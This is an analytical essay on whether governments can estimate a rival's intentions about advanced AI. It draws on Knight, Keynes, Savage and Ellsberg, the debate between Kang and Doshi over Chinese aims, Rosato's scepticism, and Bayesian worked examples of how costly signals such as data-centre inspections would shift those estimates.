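# Whether a Rival's AI Intentions Are Deeply Uncertain or Merely Hard to Estimate

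## Risk, uncertainty and what a state's intention is

The United States and China both develop advanced artificial intelligence, and each government makes its AI policy while watching the other. Either could offer restraint by slowing work on its most capable systems, or accepting limits on them, in the expectation that the other will do the same. If the rival reciprocates, both countries gain time to make their systems safe, but if it uses the pause to catch up or pull ahead, the government that held back loses ground it may never recover. A government has to decide whether to make the offer before it knows how its rival will respond.

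Scholars disagree about whether a government can put useful odds on a rival's response. Their disagreement draws on an older one in economics and philosophy about which uncertain events have probabilities at all.

### Probabilities with and without numbers

The American economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), distinguished three ways of arriving at a probability. A gambler can work out the odds on a fair die by reasoning alone. An insurer can work out the chance of a house fire by counting how many houses burned in the past. A manufacturer considering whether to enlarge his factory can do neither, because he has no large group of similar cases to count, so he relies on what Knight called an estimate. Knight used "risk" for situations in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of cases, and "uncertainty" for those in which they do not, usually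 because the situation is too unusual to group with others. Later writers use "Knightian uncertainty" for situations in which nobody can give the outcomes a well-founded probability. An offer of restraint on advanced AI looks much closer to the manufacturer's situation than to the gambler's.

Knight drew this line less sharply than many who cite him. He thought the insurer's problem and the manufacturer's differed only in degree, and that a case with no basis for comparison at all probably never occurs. He insisted that the manufacturer does judge the probability of an outcome, and then judges how far to trust that estimate. Knight proposed testing such judgments by collecting one person's decisions across all sorts of situations, rather than collecting similar situations, and seeing how often that person was right. A forecaster's record can therefore lend some support to an estimate about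 an unprecedented event.

John Maynard Keynes published *A Treatise on Probability* in the same year. As Runde (2021) explains in *Probability, risk and uncertainty*, Keynes took a probability to be the strength of the logical link between a hypothesis and the evidence for it. He thought most of these probabilities have no numerical value and some pairs cannot even be ranked. An analyst who agreed with Keynes could say that a rival will more likely than not keep an agreement, but have no grounds for choosing 60 per cent over 75. Keynes also distinguished which way evidence points from its weight, meaning how much evidence there is. Two analysts may both think compliance likely, even though one has ten years of inspection reports and the other has a single speech.

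In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage offered a way to assign probabilities without statistics. He built on the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who described a belief of one third as one that would lead a person to bet at two to one. Savage set out rules for consistent choice. A person who follows them can rank all the options and, when comparing two, ignores any outcome that is the same under both, which Savage called the sure-thing principle. The event on which she would rather stake a prize also stays the same when the prize grows. Savage proved that anyone who follows his full set of rules acts as if every event had a probability. Suppose an official would rather stake a $100 prize on "the rival breaks the agreement within five years" than on a wheel with a 30 per cent chance of winning, but would switch to the wheel at 35 per cent. Her probability for a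 breach then lies between those two figures, and Knight's unmeasurable uncertainty has become ordinary risk. Savage's rules ensure only that her choices are consistent, so her probability can still be badly wrong.

Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, posed the standard challenge to Savage in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). He imagined two urns. Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and Urn II holds 50 red and 50 black. A player wins $100 for drawing a named colour. Most people do not care which colour they bet on in either urn, but they would rather draw from Urn II whether the prize is on red or black. If choices reveal the probabilities people assign, these people think red and black are both likelier in Urn II than in Urn I. Those beliefs cannot both be correct, because the probabilities of red and black in each urn must add up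 to one.

His other example uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, in an unknown mix. People commonly prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but the same people commonly prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". The second choice differs from the first only in that yellow wins under both options, so the sure-thing principle requires the preference to stay the same. No set of probabilities can fit both answers, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse.

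Ellsberg put the questions to people he knew, under what he called "absolutely nonexperimental conditions", and gave no tallies, though he cited a nearly identical experiment by the economist John Chipman with similar results. This is weak evidence of how most people choose. But Savage had claimed that reasonable people would want to obey his rules once they had thought about them, and even a few careful dissenters are evidence against that claim. Some of Ellsberg's respondents, including the economist Paul Samuelson, followed the rules. Others, including Savage himself when Ellsberg last asked him, broke the rules and kept breaking them after thinking again.

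Ellsberg's explanation was that people respond to what he called ambiguity, as well as to the odds and the stakes. Ambiguity depends on the amount, type, reliability and consistency of the information they have. It can be high even when information is plentiful, if the evidence conflicts. He expected to find it in cases such as research and development, a new president's performance and "the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent".

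### Rules for choosing

In Bayesian analysis, which follows Savage, the chooser gives each possibility a probability, revises it as evidence arrives, and picks the option with the best expected result. Where the evidence does not support a single number, the chooser may have only a range, such as zero to two thirds for the probability of drawing a black ball from Ellsberg's urn of 90 balls. *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000), a Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, describes how a Bayesian can still reach a single distribution, by assigning probabilities to the candidate distributions and averaging over them. The paper also gives the objection that someone who knows too little to pick one distribution usually knows too little to justify the weights. Weighting the distributions equally is also a choice that needs a reason.

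Other rules, called robust rules, are meant to give acceptable results across many possibilities or probabilities without relying on a single estimate. Maximin means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. A government that thinks the worst outcome is being overtaken after showing restraint will therefore withhold the offer, however improbable that outcome is. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest shortfall from the best available choice is smallest, so the government must also count what it would lose by withholding the offer from a rival who would have reciprocated.

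Ellsberg noted that theorists usually prescribe such rules for complete ignorance, and that his players were not completely ignorant. They knew that a third of the balls were red. Nor could maximin or minimax regret explain what they did. He proposed a compromise for people in this middle position. For each option, take the expected payoff under the best estimate (est) and the lowest expected payoff within the reasonable range (min), and weight the two by ρ, the chooser's confidence in the best estimate:

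index = ρ × est + (1 − ρ) × min

The index reproduces the common answers when a win is worth 6 units, a loss is worth nothing, the best estimate for each colour is one third, and ρ is one quarter.

| Bet | Expected payoff, best estimate | Lowest expected payoff in the range | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Black | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red or yellow | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Black or yellow | 4 | 4 | 4 |

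If confidence increases to three quarters, black rises to 1.5 and "red or yellow" to 3.5, and the gaps narrow. At full confidence, the rule gives the same answer as Bayesian analysis.

A follower of Savage will object that the best estimate already gives the bad cases their proper weight, so the index counts them twice. Ellsberg replied that he would bet on his best estimate when only pennies were at stake, but that when the stakes were high he also wanted to know how much he could reasonably expect to lose. He conceded that the rule is biased towards familiar policies, because a new policy makes people notice how little they know, while their confidence in the old one may come from overlooking its dangers. An offer of restraint on AI is a new policy, so a government that is put off by its ambiguity should check whether it understands the consequences of carrying on as before any better.

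Deep uncertainty is broader than the uncertainty in Ellsberg's urn problems. It arises when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Ellsberg's players knew which colours were in the urn and what each would pay. Officials deciding on AI may disagree about how fast the technology will advance, what a lead would be worth, and even which outcomes to consider.

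### Aims, plans and plans not yet made

A state's intention is the plan of the people with authority over its policy, since the state has no mind of its own. An intention differs from an aim, which is a lasting goal that the state's plans serve, such as regime security or technological leadership. One aim can support different plans. A government set on technological leadership might spend heavily on the largest possible models or spread cheaper ones through its factories and hospitals, and it could switch plans without giving up the aim.

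The political scientist Sebastian Rosato distinguishes a state's current intentions, which are its present plans, from its future intentions, which are the plans it will have after it reconsiders. He argues that great powers can seldom be confident about either. For an offer of restraint, future intentions often matter more. A ten-year agreement depends on what leaders will want in its eighth year, and some of those leaders may not yet hold office.

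The phrase "AI intentions" covers several separate questions: whether the rival seeks AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks), whether it would exploit another country's restraint, whether it would keep an agreement, and how it would use a lead.

Whether a rival seeks AGI is mostly a question about its current intentions, and its budgets, orders for computer chips and instructions to laboratories are all relevant evidence. The answer may still be mixed if the country's leading firms pursue AGI while its ministries care more about applying existing AI. Whether the rival would exploit another state's restraint is a question about a situation that has not arisen, and possibly nobody in its government has planned for it. Even a state with no interest in AGI could use another's pause to catch up in chips or military systems.

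Whether a government keeps an agreement depends on more than goodwill. A hostile government may comply because inspectors would catch it cheating, and a friendly one may fail to comply because it cannot control its own companies. Evidence that a country is racing towards AGI is therefore not enough to show that it would break a treaty. How the country would use a lead is harder to predict than whether it will race or comply, because that depends on what the technology can do and who is in power when the lead appears.

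### Hidden plans and unsettled ones

In 2007 the political scientist Brian Rathbun distinguished four meanings of "uncertainty" in international relations, each belonging to a different school. Realists mean fear, since no higher authority protects states and each must consider that another might attack. Rationalists, who model politics as bargaining, mean ignorance. A rival knows its own preferences but has reasons to misrepresent them, and better information would remove the ignorance. Cognitivists, who study how leaders think, mean confusion, where information is available but so complex or ambiguous that people misread it. Constructivists mean indeterminacy. They argue that states work out their interests and identities partly through dealing with one another, so at a given moment there may be no fact about what a state wants.

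If a rival's plan is hidden, the uncertainty is ignorance in Rathbun's sense. Somebody in Beijing or Washington knows the plan, and a stolen memo would reveal it. Indeterminacy means that the plan is not yet settled, so even a perfect spy would find nothing, or only competing drafts. Confusion is a separate problem, because a government may obtain the right memo and still misunderstand it.

Townsend, Hunt and Rady (2024) examined Knight's published and unpublished writings in *Chance, probability, and uncertainty at the edge of human reasoning*. They found that he rejected what he called the ignorance theory, which holds that the course of events is already fixed and uncertainty is only a gap in our knowledge of it. On their reading, Knight thought the future was partly open, and his account of uncertainty combined that openness with people's partial knowledge and subjective beliefs. They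 acknowledge that scholars still argue over what he meant. If Townsend, Hunt and Rady are right, better intelligence could reduce Knightian uncertainty but never remove it.

The distinction between hidden and unsettled plans does not match the distinction between risk and Knightian uncertainty. The contents of Ellsberg's Urn I are already fixed, yet many sensible people will not act on a probability for them. Everyone agrees, however, that the chance of rolling a six is one in six, even though the result is not settled until the die is thrown. Evidence that a rival has not made up its mind therefore does not establish that probabilities are useless, nor does evidence that a plan exists establish that anyone can estimate it well.

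Whether a rival's plan is hidden or unsettled does affect how a government can deal with the uncertainty. Knight listed several ways of coping with uncertainty, including better prediction and control of the future. If the plan is hidden, the government can improve its predictions through more intelligence, closer reading and inspections. If the plan is unsettled, the government can also try to influence it, because the rival's leaders will consider whether it offers restraint when they decide. But this also makes the estimate harder, because the chance that the rival will reciprocate then depends partly on the government's own actions.

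Three positions on Chinese and American AI intentions follow from these distinctions. The first is that the intentions are stable dispositions, which a government can estimate from intelligence, doctrine and conduct. The second is that they are hidden or not yet formed, so a government should not base its strategy on an estimate of them. The third is that some of them are not yet formed, but forecasters can still assign them useful probabilities.

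## The case that a rival's aims are stable and can be estimated

People who think a government can estimate its rival's intentions usually start from the rival's aims, because aims change more slowly than plans. A ruling party goes on wanting to rule, a country keeps the same neighbours, and officials who have spent their careers working under an ideology rarely drop it when a new leader arrives. If aims come from sources this durable, what an analyst learned about a rival ten years ago is still useful.

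China is the usual example. Brookings' *What does China really want?* contrasts it with Russia, where Vladimir Putin personally drives much of the strategy. On this view, China's foreign policy has changed a good deal, but with more underlying continuity. Perry World House's *The Defensive Aggressor* argues that China's core objectives have hardly changed since the People's Republic was founded in 1949, although its strategy for protecting them has changed.

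The other half of the argument is that states write their aims down. The Chinese Communist Party has about 100 million members, so its leaders cannot direct them all in secret. The leaders use speeches, newspapers and formal documents to tell officials what matters most. If they misstated their priorities in those texts to fool foreigners, they would also mislead the people who carry out the policy.

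Scobell and He (2026), in *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong*, recommend guarding against propaganda by comparing what Beijing publishes for foreigners with what it publishes at home. They think the priorities are consistent across the two, and that there is plenty of evidence for working out what Beijing intends. Their main evidence is a May 2025 white paper on national security, the first of its kind, in which Beijing calls the Party's hold on power the most fundamental thing to protect.

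### Twelve thousand articles

In *What Does China Want?*, published in *International Security*, Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) applied this approach to 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping. They challenged the view, common in Washington, that China wants to replace the United States as the dominant power, and concluded that China's aims are "unambiguous, enduring, and limited". By limited they meant that China cares about its borders, sovereignty and foreign economic relations, and that its leaders worry more about stability at home than about expansion abroad.

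Kang and colleagues used computer-assisted text analysis to follow China's stated goals over time. They chose sources that carry the leadership's authority: speeches by Xi and other senior officials, the Party Central Committee's newspaper *People's Daily*, and *Qiushi*, a magazine that publicises the Party's latest policies. They looked closely at two phrases that sound combative, "struggle" and "rise of the East, decline of the West", and at the assurance that China has "no intention to replace the United States".

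Several of the results appear in Kang, Wong and Chan's *What China Doesn’t Want* (2025), a shorter article in *Foreign Affairs*. The phrase about the rising East, which Western commentators often quote, appeared in only 32 *People's Daily* articles, and Xi often follows it with the assurance about not replacing the United States. He mentioned the United States in 176 speeches between 2012 and 2024, and the dominant theme was cooperation. The researchers also read 290 speeches by Xi and his foreign ministers and found no stated wish for China to become a hegemon that sets the world's rules alone. According to a review posted with an interview of the three on the Sinica podcast's site, "struggle" mostly refers to domestic problems such as corruption and poverty.

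The claim that these aims are enduring depends on history more than on word counts. In 1895 a Qing negotiator told Japan that China could not cede Taiwan, and in 1958 Mao Zedong said much the same. China's line around the South China Sea comes from a map the previous, Nationalist government published in 1948, and the Communists removed two of its dashes in 1957. China gave up land to settle its border with North Korea in the 1960s and signed border treaties with Vietnam in 1999 and 2000. Kang and colleagues infer that China's aims have not grown with its power, although many scholars expect a rising state's ambitions to grow.

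This history is better evidence of stability than the speeches, because the claims survived a revolution and several changes of leader, but it is weaker evidence that the aims are limited. Denny Roy of the East-West Center in Honolulu, writing in Asia Times, points out that China began with enormous claims, so it had little need to add new ones. He argues that China has changed how forcefully it pursues them. He also disputes that inward-looking aims make a state safe to deal with. Mao's fear that his new regime would not survive with an American ally on its border may have been decisive in his choice to send troops into Korea in 1950.

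### Doshi's reading of the Party's documents

Rush Doshi also studied the Party's documents in *The Long Game* (2021) but reached a very different conclusion. Doshi, who later worked on China policy in the Biden White House, gathered memoirs, biographies and daily records of senior officials from libraries, bookshops in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and Chinese online sellers. He gives special weight to formal statements that represent agreement among the leadership, ranking the Party line first, then the guideline, then the policy. He does not think texts alone can show that China has a grand strategy, so he also looks for institutions able to coordinate one and conduct that fits it.

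Doshi concluded that since the end of the Cold War China has tried to displace the United States, first in Asia and then globally. The aim has stayed the same, but the strategy has changed twice, each time after Chinese leaders revised their view of American power. The Tiananmen Square killings in 1989, the Gulf War and the collapse of the Soviet Union led them to see the United States as a grave threat, and they tried quietly to weaken its hold over China. The Party's guideline was to hide China's capabilities and bide its time. After the financial crisis of 2008 they thought the United States was weakening, and began building a regional order of their own. They turned to displacing it globally after Britain voted to leave the European Union and Donald Trump was elected in 2016.

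Doshi's evidence from China's conduct includes its navy. In the first period China bought mines, submarines and anti-ship missiles, which could keep American ships away, and put off buying aircraft carriers. After 2008 it invested in carriers, amphibious forces and overseas bases. These investments are better evidence of China's aims than another speech would be, because a fleet is far more expensive. Even so, a country could want carriers to protect its trade, or to press its claim to Taiwan, without wanting to lead the world.

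The textual evidence for that larger ambition relies heavily on one phrase, "great changes unseen in a century". A senior official introduced it in an essay a week before Trump's inauguration in January 2017, and Xi used it at a meeting of China's ambassadors late that year. Doshi (2021), in *Great Changes Unseen in a Century*, takes it to mean that American decline has given China an opening. He acknowledges that Xi often refers to decline indirectly, and he relies on Chinese scholars and semi-official commentators to explain what Xi means. One of them, Zhang Yunling, expected China to rank first in overall strength by 2050. These writers may well understand the leadership's thinking, but they have less authority than the Party documents that Doshi ranks highest.

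Even a sympathetic reader can apply the ranking and get a different result. Mattis (2021), in *A Thorough Explanation of China's Long-Term Strategy*, praised Doshi for setting it out, then argued that he had not followed it when interpreting the slogan "community of common destiny". Doshi treats the slogan as largely regional, but Mattis cites a Chinese white paper that plainly applies it to the whole world, and thinks Beijing's ambitions were global earlier than Doshi allows. Mattis also regrets that the book leaves out the Party's internal feuds. He thinks including them would strengthen the case for stable aims, since many were about who would hold power rather than what to do with it.

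### The letters of 2026

*International Security* published four letters about the Kang study in *Correspondence* in summer 2026, including one by Doshi (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026).

Jamie Gruffydd-Jones (2026), a political scientist, welcomed the challenge to the consensus on China in *Correspondence* but objected to inferring what China wants from data on what it says it wants. Kang, Wong and Chan had conceded in the original article that it is "impossible to know whether the stated goals are empty rhetoric", but added that the words at least show what China wants its own people to believe. Gruffydd-Jones replied that a government can want its people to believe something it does not believe itself.

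Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall questioned the counting in their letter, warning that "focusing on frequency can miss crucial pieces of evidence" (quoted in Doshi and colleagues). Beijing usually attacks the United States through euphemisms, so a search for the country's name will find the friendly passages and miss many of the hostile ones. Chatham House (2025) gives this worry some support. It tracked how hostile China thinks the United States is with a different set of keywords in *People's Daily*, and it lists "hegemony", "Cold War mentality" and "bloc politics" among the familiar terms for Beijing's concern about American power.

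The letters also include the argument that stable goals may matter less than they seem to. Even if Beijing's goals haven't changed, it now acts more often and takes more risks because it has the means to.

Kang, Wong and Chan published a reply alongside the letters. They had already restated their position that January in *China’s ambitions are narrower than Washington thinks* (2026), which distinguished the disruption China causes through its size from a deliberate attempt to change the world order. The newsletter Pekingnology further defended the study by arguing that once the Party has taught a peaceful message in schools, on the evening news and in its own training courses, contradicting it becomes politically damaging. Beijing may therefore have limited its own freedom of action, whether or not it was sincere. This answers Gruffydd-Jones better than an appeal to sincerity would, but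 it depends on how much a one-party state suffers when it changes its story, and a Party that controls the press can do a lot to limit the damage.

### Why the readings differ

Like Doshi, Kang and his co-authors think that China's leaders have had lasting aims since well before Xi took power, and that a careful outsider can find those aims in the Party's own words. But they and Doshi reach almost opposite conclusions about whether China wants to displace the United States.

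Doshi and Kang's team differ partly because they look at different evidence. Doshi relies most on a phrase that is not among the three Kang and his colleagues singled out, so the figure of 32 articles does not test his argument. They also disagree about what makes a phrase important. Someone who counts words will give little weight to a rare expression, while someone who ranks documents by authority may care about a single use if Xi chose it for a speech that resets foreign policy.

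The deeper disagreement is over whether a government with hegemonic ambitions would reveal them in its speeches. Kang and his colleagues treat the absence of hegemonic language as evidence that China has no such ambitions. Roy thinks a government would hide them because they sound dishonourable. If he is right, Chinese speeches would read much the same whether or not the ambitions existed, so counting more speeches would not resolve the question.

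Scobell and He are closer to Kang's view, but for somewhat different reasons. They regard Chinese grand strategy as an interpretation by scholars, and think Beijing's short- and medium-term plans are much easier to discern. To find those plans, they ask what Beijing considers its core interests, what it thinks threatens them and how it usually responds. They argue that Washington could have used these questions to anticipate the trade war of April 2025. The Trump administration imposed tariffs of 125 per cent and expected China, as an exporting country, to give in. Beijing retaliated with tariffs and restrictions on rare earths, which Scobell and He attribute to its leaders' fear of looking weak at home. Their explanation is plausible, but they offered it after the event, when it was easier to see which interest would prevail.

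They also warn that China makes the same sort of estimate about the United States, often badly, by inferring hostile intentions from American military and economic strength. In a 2024 survey by Tsinghua University, 87.5 per cent of Chinese respondents said the American goal was to contain China's development. An American offer of restraint on AI would therefore reach people who already have a firm view of American aims.

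The choice of reading matters in practice for AI. Doshi lists AI among the technologies China hopes to lead in as part of displacing the United States, and US intelligence agencies have publicly attributed a similar aim to Beijing. A government that accepts this will expect China to use an American pause to get ahead. A government persuaded by Kang and his colleagues will see more room for a bargain, as long as it does not threaten the Party's rule. But neither reading is enough to estimate the probability that China would keep a particular limit, because that also depends on inspection. Even an inward-looking state may cheat if it thinks AI will help it stay in power.

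### Hidden types and costly signals

Game theorists can use both readings without first deciding which is right. In papers published in 1967 and 1968, the economist John Harsanyi considered games in which a player does not know what the others want. He proposed treating each unknown player as one of several possible types, each with a fixed set of preferences. The analysis proceeds as if chance had picked the rival's type before the game, with known odds, and only the rival knew the result. The other player starts from those odds and revises them after each move the rival makes.

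When analyzing an offer of restraint, it may be enough to distinguish two types of rival. A willing type would keep a limit on advanced AI if the other side did, and an unwilling type would break it. The government does not know which type it faces, but it can ask how likely each would be to give a particular speech or take a particular step. The more those likelihoods differ, the more the government can learn from the speech or step.

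Speeches usually fail this test because they are cheap talk, the game theorists' term for messages that require no sacrifice and bind nobody. A rival that is unwilling to hold back will make the same promises as a willing one, because if others believe it, they will hold back while it moves ahead. The political scientist James Fearon made this incentive to misrepresent central to his explanation of why states sometimes go to war when both would prefer a bargain.

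A costly signal is an act that a state with hostile plans would find too damaging to its interests to imitate. Fearon distinguished two ways to send one. A government sinks costs when it takes on an expense at once, whatever happens later, as when it mobilises troops. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer only if it goes back on its word, as when it makes a public promise that voters would punish it for breaking. If Pekingnology is right about the Party's peaceful message at home, that message also ties the Party's hands, so it is more than cheap talk.

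Andrew Kydd, another political scientist, applied the idea to reassurance. A trustworthy state can reassure a rival by making a concession that leaves it somewhat exposed. The concession must be small enough for a trustworthy state to risk, but large enough that a state planning to exploit its rival would refuse. His main example was Mikhail Gorbachev, whose arms concessions and troop withdrawals in the late 1980s persuaded many Western leaders that Soviet intentions had changed.

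Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) applied costly signals to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They sorted the signals into four categories, the first two from Fearon. Public statements of AI policy can tie a government's hands. Licensing rules for algorithms and large investments in testing facilities are sunk costs. Instalment costs fall due over time, as when a country agrees to continuing verification of its AI systems or to an accounting of the chips in its data centres. The sender pays reducible costs at the start but may later recover them. For example, a developer that invests in interpretable models may end up with a better product.

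Chip accounting looks like the most useful way to judge whether a rival would keep a limit. A state that intends to comply loses some secrecy by accepting it, but a state that intends to cheat also has to hide a large computing project from the people counting the chips, so the measure is a much greater burden for it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term fakeability for how easily someone could send a signal without doing what it advertises. Announcing a safety institute is easy to fake. Letting foreign inspectors into a data centre is much harder to fake, although a state might still keep a second data centre secret.

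AI complicates the method because companies do much of the development and, as CSET notes, their motives may differ from those of their governments. The report gives the example of the American company Anthropic, which held back its chatbot Claude until a competitor had released a similarly capable product. The delay was costly, but observers could learn from it about Anthropic and very little about the US government. Imbrie and colleagues think that matching messages from officials and companies can make a commitment more credible, and they warn that governments may misread a signal if they do not know enough about the technology behind it.

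### Working out the odds

Suppose a government thinks there is a 0.5 probability that its rival would keep a limit. The rival then opens its largest data centres to foreign inspectors. The government's analysts believe that willing types would do this 80 per cent of the time and unwilling types 30 per cent of the time. Out of 100 imaginary rivals, 50 are willing and 40 of those open their doors. Another 50 are unwilling, and 15 of those do the same. That makes 55 rivals who open their doors, of whom 40 are willing:

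P(willing | inspections) = 40 ÷ 55 ≈ 0.73

Now suppose the rival's leader only gives a speech promising to honour the limit. The analysts think 90 per cent of willing types would give it, and 85 per cent of unwilling ones. The same calculation gives 45 ÷ 87.5, or 0.51, so the speech barely changes the government's estimate. If the rival does neither thing, that is also evidence.

| Evidence | Willing types who provide it | Unwilling types who provide it | Probability of a willing rival if it appears | Probability if it does not |
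|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening data centres to inspectors | 80% | 30% | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| A speech promising to comply | 90% | 85% | 0.51 | 0.40 |

A rival that refuses inspections after a serious request does more damage to its credibility than any speech could repair. About 17 speeches would move the estimate of its aims as far as opening the data centres would, but only if each speech were independent evidence. Speeches that repeat an official line are far from independent. This is a problem for any study that relies on the number of texts, since thousands of articles written to the same instructions may amount to only a few pieces of evidence.

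The calculation also shows how people who start far apart could move closer to agreement. One official who has read Kang might start at 0.8, and another who has read Doshi at 0.2. After the inspections begin, they move to 0.91 and 0.40. After three independent costly acts of the same strength, they reach 0.99 and 0.83. They still disagree, but by much less, and both now think the rival will probably comply.

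This works only if they agree on what the acts mean. If the more suspicious official thinks 60 per cent of unwilling rivals would also admit inspectors, perhaps because they have hidden their best chips elsewhere, the first act moves her only from 0.20 to 0.25. The percentages are judgments, and there is no long record of AI agreements to check them against. Still, the method makes the officials say where they differ. They can then argue about how easily a state could hide a data centre, which engineers and inspectors can investigate, instead of whether China is trustworthy in general.

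The method also works only if the rival's type stays fixed. Suppose instead that each year there is a 10 per cent chance that new leaders or a new situation will make the rival reconsider from scratch, with even odds of ending up willing. Without new evidence, the estimate of 0.73 then falls back to 0.60 by the eighth year of an agreement. Annual inspections could supply that evidence, which is one reason to prefer signals that require repeated sacrifices from the rival.

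Scobell and He are confident that they can read China's present aims, but less confident about its future ones. They think gaining Taiwan could lead Beijing to want more, perhaps a sphere of influence across the western Pacific. They call this speculation, and consider such a change unlikely without a geopolitical shock of that size. A decisive lead in AI might also be a large enough shock.

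## The case that a rival's intentions are hidden or not yet formed

A government that revises its estimate of a rival's intentions after an inspection or a speech assumes that the rival has a plan and that the rival's conduct reveals some of it. Sebastian Rosato accepts that the plan exists but doubts that outsiders can learn much about it. Other scholars doubt that a rival always has a plan. People often treat these objections as one because both imply that intentions are uncertain, but better intelligence would help only with Rosato's.

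### Plans in a few people's heads

Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argues against the many scholars who think great powers can judge one another's intentions with confidence. His 2015 policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, applies the argument to the United States and China. He defines intentions as plans to threaten or use force over the medium to long term. This definition leaves out much of what a government might plan to do with AI, but most of his reasons apply to those plans too.

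Rosato first argues that only a handful of people know a great power's plans for dealing with a major rival, even in a democracy. They want to keep those plans secret, face little pressure to reveal them, and can lie if pressed. Outsiders have to rely on what he later called secondhand information, meaning a state's declarations, interests and actions. He thinks all of it fits both peaceful and hostile plans.

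Declarations are unreliable partly because hostile states give false reassurance, which is the usual worry. Rosato adds that a peaceful state may talk tough to deter potential attackers. False toughness matters as much for AI, since a government that boasts of winning the AI race may be afraid of losing it.

Interests are hard to identify, and Rosato thinks knowing them would not reveal a state's intentions anyway. Historians with the archives of Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union still argue over whether those states wanted security or hegemony in Europe. Even a state that wants only security may decide that the safest course is to eliminate its rivals. If that is right, Kang and his colleagues could be correct that China's aims are limited, and Washington would still not know what China planned to do.

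He finds shared ideology and democracy no more reassuring. Germany, which he counts as a liberal power, fought four other liberal great powers in the First World War. Elected leaders control what the public learns about foreign affairs, so they can often go to war even when voters want peace.

Rosato argues that great powers seldom take actions that would reveal their intentions. Deep cuts in weapons would leave a state exposed, so even peaceful states avoid them. Buying only defensive weapons doesn't solve the problem, because states must prepare for several missions and cannot agree on which weapons are defensive, as they found at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932. AI makes that distinction harder still, since a system that finds software flaws helps both people who want to repair them and people who want to exploit them. In his view, membership of an international institution proves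 little when the institution cannot punish its strongest members, and past conduct is a guide only if the leader, the leader's goals and the conditions at home and abroad all stay the same.

Rosato considers future intentions a much bigger problem than current ones. New people take office, and those already there reconsider when power shifts or new alliances form. He also lists technological innovation as a reason great powers revise their plans. A treaty on advanced AI would have to survive a series of such innovations, some produced by the parties themselves.

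### Four critics and an answer

Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen replied to Rosato in *International Security* in the winter of 2015–16. Each had already developed an account of how states judge one another, and Rosato's argument challenged them all.

In Glaser's theory, a state's doubt about a rival's motives can grow or shrink. The rival can reduce it by choosing forces that protect its own territory but are of little use for conquest. How much the remaining doubt matters depends on how easily states can defend themselves. In a 2011 article on China, Glaser argued that nuclear weapons and the width of the Pacific give both China and the United States a good deal of protection, so neither needs to be sure of the other's goodwill. That protection would be much weaker if a lead in AI enabled one side to disarm the other.

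*Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, also published in *International Security*, places Glaser's kind of argument within a longer debate among realists. Offensive realists hold that states cannot know each other's motives, while defensive realists think a state can reveal its own by changing its military posture. The article criticises defensive realists for not fully explaining what makes such reassurance possible and what hinders it.

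In Kydd's account, a state trusts another when it thinks the other is likely enough to prefer cooperation that cooperating is worth the risk. The required probability depends on what each side could gain or lose. Rosato's standard of confidence is therefore stricter than Kydd's. Kydd's work on reassurance also shows how states can reach the required probability through costly signals.

Haas and Owen both emphasise ideology. Haas argues that leaders feel more threatened by states whose governing ideas differ greatly from their own, and that Western leaders came to see Soviet intentions differently as Gorbachev moved towards liberal ideas. Owen argues that liberal governments tend to trust states they regard as liberal, and that open debate constrains both sides. These accounts may explain well how allies came to trust each other, but they offer little reassurance about the United States and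 the Chinese Communist Party, whose ideologies differ so much that Haas's theory would predict mutual fear.

Rosato gave his fullest answer in a 2021 book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*. In one chapter, *Against Optimism*, he rejects six claims made by optimists. They say that states sometimes get direct access to a rival's plans; that a rival's declarations, interests and actions can each be reliable evidence of its intentions; that many weak clues add up to a strong one; and that present intentions are a guide to future ones. Rosato concludes that great powers find it almost impossible to trust each other.

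Rosato has a point about weak clues. A state that sets out to deceive will try to stage them, and many staged clues together are no better evidence than many speeches repeating an official line. But the state has to maintain the deception in its budgets, laboratories and purchasing as well as its speeches, which gets harder as the number of clues grows.

He also tested the theory against historical cases in which great powers are supposed to have trusted each other, a demanding test because these cases most favour his opponents. The cases were Germany and Russia in Bismarck's time, Britain and the United States around 1900, France and Germany and also Japan and the United States in the 1920s, and the two superpowers at the end of the Cold War. He found that all of these powers remained acutely uncertain of each other's intentions and kept competing for security.

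In *Sebastian Rosato, Intentions in Great Power Politics*, a review of the book, Irfan (2023) accepted most of this but questioned two of the cases. On Rosato's own account, Britain and the Soviet Union each stopped competing because they ran short of resources. Irfan doubts that the Soviet Union was still a great power by then. If it wasn't, its rivalry with the United States is a poor test of how great powers behave.

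Kydd and Rosato read the end of the Cold War differently, but their findings conflict less than they seem to. An American official who put the chance of hostile Soviet plans at 80 per cent in 1985 and 40 per cent in 1989 would have changed his mind a great deal and still been acutely uncertain.

### Doubt without confidence still leaves odds

Rosato's argument is about whether a state can be confident that its rival is benign, which is a high standard. If a government starts out 50 per cent sure that its rival is willing to keep a limit on AI, and wants to be 95 per cent sure, it needs evidence 19 times as likely to come from a willing rival as from an unwilling one. On the illustrative figures used earlier, a willing rival is only about 2.7 times as likely as an unwilling one to open its data centres to inspectors. The rival would have to take three independent steps of that kind, and Rosato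 would say that few great powers ever do.

After one such step, however, the government's estimate is already 73 per cent. That falls short of trust, but an official can use it. An act can be consistent with both good and bad plans, as Rosato observes, and still be informative. It would be uninformative only if both kinds of rival were equally likely to perform it, and even then the government would keep the estimate it started with.

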